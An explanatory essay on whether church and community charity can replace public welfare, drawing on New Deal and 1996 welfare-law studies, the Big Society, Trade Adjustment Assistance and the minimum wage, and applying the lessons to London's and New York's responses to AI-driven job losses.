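In 1926 American congregations spent over $150 million on projects other than their own upkeep. State and local governments together spent about $60 million on programmes that the Census Bureau classed as charitable, and the federal government spent almost nothing on relief. During the Depression, public aid grew more than sixfold between 1933 and 1939 under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, while church charity fell.

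A slump can increase the need for relief and reduce church donations at the same time, so rising relief spending and falling church charity don't by themselves show that one caused the other. Gruber and Hungerman used the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations to measure church charity in each state from 1929 to 1939. They then looked for differences in relief that had nothing to do with church finances. The amount of New Deal money a state got tended to vary with how long its representatives had served on the House Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending, and changes in that seniority were mostly due to political luck.

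They found that each dollar of relief reduced church charity by about 3 cents. A second method, based on constitutional limits on how states could pay for relief, gave a somewhat larger effect. Church charity at the start of the period was only about a tenth of the New Deal's eventual size, so the loss was large for the churches:

fall in church charity = $0.03 ÷ $0.10 = 30%

Church charity fell by an estimated 3 cents for each New Deal dollar, so 97 cents of each dollar was additional help. The 3 cents is easy to confuse with the 30% by which church charity fell. *The Church and Public Assistance* (2021), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, reports that donations fell by 30 cents per dollar, which would mean that almost a third of the relief merely replaced help from churches. A fall that large was impossible, because churches would have cut only about 10 cents per dollar even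 if they had ended all their charity.

Both the Depression and the New Deal reduced churches' charitable work. According to *Religion and the Great Depression*, religious institutions had expanded this work in the decades before the slump, which then wiped out much of what they had built. Gruber and Hungerman estimate that the New Deal can explain virtually all of the decline between 1933 and 1939. The two accounts are compatible if the slump did most of its damage before 1933.

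The study's measure of charity includes foreign missions and money that congregations sent to their denomination's headquarters, so some of the money it counts never reached poor families nearby. The six denominations it covers do not include the Catholic Church or the main Black denominations, so the study can't show how relief affected the churches that most immigrants and Black Americans attended.

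### What churches did when benefits shrank

The 1996 welfare law provides a test in the opposite direction, because it removed many non-citizens' right to benefits. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of poor households receiving Food Stamps fell from 26.3% to 19.1% among those headed by a non-citizen, but only from 23.8% to 20.5% among those headed by a citizen. *Are church and state substitutes?* (Hungerman, 2005) used records from 10,894 congregations of the Presbyterian Church (USA) to test whether churches spent more on their communities in counties where more people had lost benefits.

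In a county where the non-citizen share of the population was 10 percentage points higher than elsewhere, welfare spending fell after the law by about $31 per resident relative to other counties. Presbyterian congregations there spent about $12.50 more per member on local projects, or 40 cents for each dollar of that fall. Roughly half of Americans belonged to a church, so if every church had reacted as the Presbyterian ones did, the extra spending would have been about $6.25 per resident, or 20 cents for each dollar withdrawn. The higher estimate, 38 cents, leaves out Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

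Several checks support the finding that churches reacted to the cuts. Church attendance and church spending on salaries and utilities did not change measurably. Other anti-poverty programmes, which the law mostly did not change, did not shrink in the same counties.

The size of the effect is much less certain than the range of 20 to 38 cents suggests. The margin of error around the lower estimate runs from about 6 to 34 cents, and that doesn't account for the possibility that Baptists, Catholics or Muslims may have reacted differently from Presbyterians.

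The source of the money is also unclear. Members' donations did not rise detectably, and Hungerman suggests that churches may have used several sources, such as rental income, money they would have sent to the national denomination, or bequests, which can be spent only once. The records do not identify who received the help. A church might have opened a food pantry that served mainly citizens, while a Mexican family that had lost its Food Stamps lived too far away to use it.

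Church charity replaced part of the withdrawn public spending, so its critics have to accept that it responds to need and that some public spending replaces help that would have come anyway. But it did not replace 62 to 80 cents of each dollar withdrawn, which its supporters have to accept. A minister who judged a cut by counting new food pantries would miss this larger loss.

Churches would also struggle to do much more. In Hungerman's data, the four welfare programmes cost about $889 per resident a year, while the Presbyterian congregations spent about $57 per member on charity. If half of all residents belonged to churches like these, the churches would have to spend an extra $178 per member to make up a 10% cut in full, quadrupling their charitable spending.

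The scale of the change may partly explain why the response was so much larger in the 1990s than in the 1930s. In the county described above, the cut was about as large as the churches' existing charity. The New Deal was ten times as large. If AI put millions of people out of work within a few years, the 1930s might be the better guide to how much of the gap churches could fill.

Neither study tests Wolch's political claim. Politicians and their supporters do make the argument she fears. President Trump's first budget, in 2017, proposed ending help with poor families' heating bills, among other cuts. Green (2017), in *Can Religious Charities Take the Place of the Welfare State?*, reported that the budget's supporters were eager to restore faith-based groups' central role in serving the poor, and questioned whether those groups could be an adequate substitute. But the administration might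 have proposed the same cuts even if churches had not run food pantries.

### Public money through religious groups

Governments can also pay religious groups to help people, and doing so need not reduce public spending. The 1996 law let American religious organisations compete for some welfare contracts without giving up their religious character, and President George W. Bush extended the policy after 2001.

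The US faith-based initiative changed less than its supporters hoped or its opponents feared. Mark Chaves and Bob Wineburg compared national surveys of congregations from 1998 and 2006–07 and found no increase in the share that received government money or provided social services. Much of the funding went to established religious charities rather than to individual churches.

Evidence on the quality of religious providers is limited. Partha Deb and Dana Jones compared people who used religious and secular job-training providers in two Indiana counties. The two groups were about equally likely to find work and started at similar hourly pay, but clients of the religious providers worked fewer hours and were less likely to get health insurance. Clients were not randomly assigned, so the religious providers may have taken on people with poorer prospects. Still, the result does not support the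 idea that faith makes job training more effective.

The law tried to protect people who did not share a provider's faith. A welfare recipient who objected to a religious provider could ask for another. That right is less useful in a small town with one provider. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at 13 publicly funded religious organisations that offered voluntary religious activities. Four did not seem to understand that they had to hold those activities at a separate time or place from the funded services.

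Britain's "Big Society" was a broader attempt to move work to communities. David Cameron, who became prime minister in 2010, wanted local groups to run more services and have more say in decisions. But his government was cutting the budgets of the councils that funded many of those groups. The National Council for Voluntary Organisations, which represents charities, estimated in 2011 that the cuts would cost the sector about £900 million a year by 2015–16. The main new source of money, Big Society Capital, had up to £600 million, but it invested the money and expected a return, and a mosque's hardship fund has no income from which to repay an investor.

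Deprived English neighbourhoods also had fewer voluntary organisations working at neighbourhood level, David Clifford found in 2012, and those they had were more likely to depend on public money. His data covered formal organisations, so they would miss informal groups such as neighbours who look after each other's children. But such groups can't easily take on a contract for job training. In 2015 the think tank Civil Exchange concluded in its final audit that the Big Society had not reached the people who needed it most.

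The Big Society fits Wolch's description in one respect, because the government asked communities to do more while it spent less. But the Big Society is weak evidence that community groups made the cuts possible, because the government was trying to reduce a large deficit after the financial crisis and would probably have made many of the same cuts without the slogan.

### People outside the community

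A congregation can decide whom to help, and many people don't belong to one. In the 2021 census, 37% of people in England and Wales said they had no religion. Some of them belong to unions, clubs or large families that could help instead, but others have no such group.

Private institutions have long been able to turn people away. Greene (2016), in *The real Depression*, describes a great-grandfather, a feldspar miner, who sent two school-aged sisters to an orphanage soon after the First World War because he couldn't afford to keep them. A third sister, who needed the most care, stayed at home because the orphanage would not admit her with a chronic illness.

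People who have fallen out with their community may find it harder to ask its institutions for help. A woman who has divorced the nephew of the man who runs the mosque's hardship fund may qualify for help, but she has to ask her ex-husband's uncle for it. Someone who has stopped believing may have to pretend otherwise. A clerk in a state benefits office can be rude and slow, but has no reason to care about an applicant's divorce or loss of faith.

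Community institutions can leave women out even when they remain members in good standing. The caste networks in Bombay found jobs mainly for men. In Israel, rabbis opposed degree courses for ultra-Orthodox women, which limited what training organisations could offer them. An intermediary that works through a community's leaders usually has to accept their views on which jobs are suitable.

Small minorities have too few people to share the fixed costs. If a full-time employment adviser costs £40,000 a year, a community of 10,000 can pay for one with £4 from each member, while a community of 400 would need £100 from each. The smaller community might share an adviser with other groups, but it would then lose some of the advantages of a common language and trust.

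Charity from the majority may not make up for this. Hungerman's *Race and Charitable Church Activity* found that all-white congregations did less charitable work where Black residents made up a larger share of the local population. *Diversity and Crowd-Out* (Hungerman, 2007) set out a theory linking a community's diversity to how far private giving replaces public spending. If people give less to those they see as different, private giving will replace the least public spending where a minority relies on its neighbours' generosity.

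Governments also leave people out. The 1996 law deliberately excluded non-citizens, and the Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm and domestic workers, who included a large share of employed Black Americans. But these exclusions were written into law, where opponents can campaign against them or challenge them in court, whereas a worker turned away by a hardship fund may never find out why.

### What the state did for displaced workers

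Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main American promise to workers who lost their jobs to imports. President Kennedy said that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact", and Congress created the programme in 1962. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), officials rejected every application for more than six years, 26 in all, because Congress had made the rules very strict and officials interpreted them even more strictly.

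Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The share of applications they approved fell from 81% in 1980 to less than 15% in both 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration became stricter. People in service jobs did not qualify until 2009, so a claims processor whose work moved to India in 2005 would have got nothing.

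The programme was also far too small when Chinese imports surged. Equitable Growth cites an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that the import competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. These totals aren't broken down by ethnicity, so they don't show whether Hispanic or Black workers were more likely to miss out.

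The help seems to have worked better than its reputation suggests. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica put the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, but it followed people for only four years, during a deep recession. Some government investigators approved far more petitions than others, so the economist Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers whose petitions happened to reach lenient or strict investigators. He found that retraining through the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, after people had given up about $10,000 while they studied. The gains faded with time in states where training was short.

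The programme also offered older workers wage insurance, which paid part of the difference if a new job paid less than the old one. Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and just below the eligibility age of 50, and found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought in more revenue than it cost. For a machinist who can't match his old wage, wage insurance addresses the loss more directly than a course does.

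Equitable Growth also argues that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the job losses. Unions came to call the programme "burial insurance". This criticism resembles the one against church charity, and it suggests that a public scheme can also become an excuse for inaction, particularly if it is too small for the problem. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would revive it.

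A simpler law did much more for Black workers. The federal minimum wage, created in 1938, at first left out farms, restaurants, nursing homes and many other services, which employed nearly a third of Black workers. Congress extended it to these industries in 1966. The economists Ellora Derenoncourt and Claire Montialoux compared earnings there with earnings in industries the law already covered. Pay rose sharply in the newly covered industries, by nearly twice as much for Black workers as for white workers. Among otherwise similar workers in those industries, a racial pay gap of about 25 log points disappeared. They found no significant job losses, and estimated that the reform explained more than a fifth of the narrowing of the national racial earnings gap in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

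The law did not mention race. It narrowed the gap because the earlier exclusions had mainly affected Black workers, and nobody had to apply for it, belong to a church or prove why their pay was low. But it came during a strong economy, and it raised pay only for people who had jobs. A similar law today would help a displaced clerk who becomes a care worker more than one who can't find work.

### Who answers for AI job losses

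These histories suggest asking whether a scheme for workers displaced by AI legally entitles them to help, whether its public funding rises when more people lose their jobs, and whether an official must answer for the results. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave certified workers a legal claim, but it never got the trust fund that Congress approved in 1974, which was meant to grow with the level of imports.

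London has gone further than most cities in preparing for AI. Its AI and Jobs Taskforce spent three months gathering evidence, and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, accepted its recommendations in July 2026. They include an early-warning system for changes in the job market, a partnership to help employers redesign work, and a "London Future Ready Guarantee". The guarantee gives young Londoners a way to show employers skills such as judgement and communication. Despite its name, it does not entitle them to a job or a course.

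The Taskforce could not have created many legal rights. *AI and Jobs Taskforce*, a page by IFOW, the research institute that supported the work, describes the Taskforce's role as advisory. GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) explains that welfare, taxation and employment law are outside either the Taskforce's remit or the London government's powers. The city can therefore identify a wave of layoffs but can't raise benefits for the people affected.

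London's funding is also fixed in advance. *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (Mayor of London, 2026) announces £18 million for young people's skills and careers and £12 million for small and medium-sized businesses. About 600,000 Londoners work in occupations with higher exposure to AI and a lower capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative ones. The full £30 million would come to £50 for each of them. Even if only one in twenty lost their jobs, it would come to just £1,000 each, and the spending is not mainly meant for people like a 50-year-old clerk.

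The Taskforce also proposed that London should keep part of the public savings from helping people into work, and the mayor has requested a meeting with the national government's AI minister to discuss this and other ideas. Keeping the savings would reward good programmes, but in a crisis the funding would fall just as more people needed help. Suppose 1,000 trainees found jobs one year, then layoffs doubled and only 500 found jobs the next. The amount London received would halve.

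London does better on the third question. Voters can remove the mayor, and the elected London Assembly can question him. In November 2026, an Assembly committee was already examining how AI affects young people's job prospects (London Assembly, *The impact of AI on youth unemployment*, 2026). But if a displaced Londoner's benefit is too low to live on, the minister responsible is in the national government, not London's.

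Community bodies have a small part in the plan so far. The Taskforce's members come from business, unions, research and local government, and none represents a faith or ethnic organisation, although the Taskforce consulted equalities groups. In a City Hall survey of 1,227 Londoners, 74% said they had taught themselves about AI, and only 4% said they had learnt through community groups or libraries. The survey ran on City Hall's own online platform, so it probably missed many people with little English or internet access, who are the most likely to learn at a community centre. Participants in a separate workshop of 43 Londoners asked for training in communities as well as workplaces, and worried that the early-warning system would overlook migrants and the self-employed.

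Community organisations in New York have acted without waiting for a city plan, and *Some in NY fret about being hit by the AI bus* (Higgins, 2026) describes several. The Knowledge House in the Bronx teaches coding and design to young people from underserved communities, and the Rev. Al Sharpton's AI Fluency Initiative teaches AI basics to adults with no technical experience. A Latino AI Summit in November drew dozens of people, most of them Latino or Black.

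These efforts have the strengths that supporters of community bodies claim. A Black office worker may be more willing to admit knowing nothing about AI in a class run by Sharpton's organisation than in front of a manager. There also seems to be demand. In a 2025 survey cited by Higgins, 67% of Black respondents felt AI was already affecting their jobs, compared with 57% of white respondents.

But no law entitles a laid-off worker to a place, the organisations don't automatically expand when layoffs rise, and their leaders answer to boards and donors. The advice on offer also leaves most of the work to the individual. Abran Maldonado, who spoke at the summit, told Higgins that jobseekers should update their résumés every month because AI tools change so fast. That may be good advice for someone looking for work this week, but it provides no income during the search and wouldn't create more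 clerical jobs even if every clerk in the Bronx followed it.

Governments could take on more of the responsibility, but most current American proposals are about information and training. New York State now requires employers to disclose when AI automation causes a mass layoff, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*. The rule informs the public about the job losses but doesn't compensate for them. Six bills introduced in Congress in the year to March 2026 mainly aim to measure AI's effect on jobs and support training, as GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* explains.

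GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. That difficulty could make a programme unworkable if it paid only people who lost their jobs to AI. Applicants for Trade Adjustment Assistance once failed because they had to prove damage from imports. GLA Economics reports signs that London's legal and accounting work is moving to freelancers in South Asia, some of whom may now be able to do the work because they have AI. An official would have to decide whether a bookkeeper in Croydon had lost her job to AI, to offshoring or to both.

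Equitable Growth therefore favours better support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with extra help for those hit by an unusual shock. It suggests the unused trust fund of 1974 as a possible model, perhaps financed by taxes on those who profit most from AI. A church or mosque could still run the classes under this scheme, and if it closed or turned the bookkeeper away, she would still have a claim on the fund.
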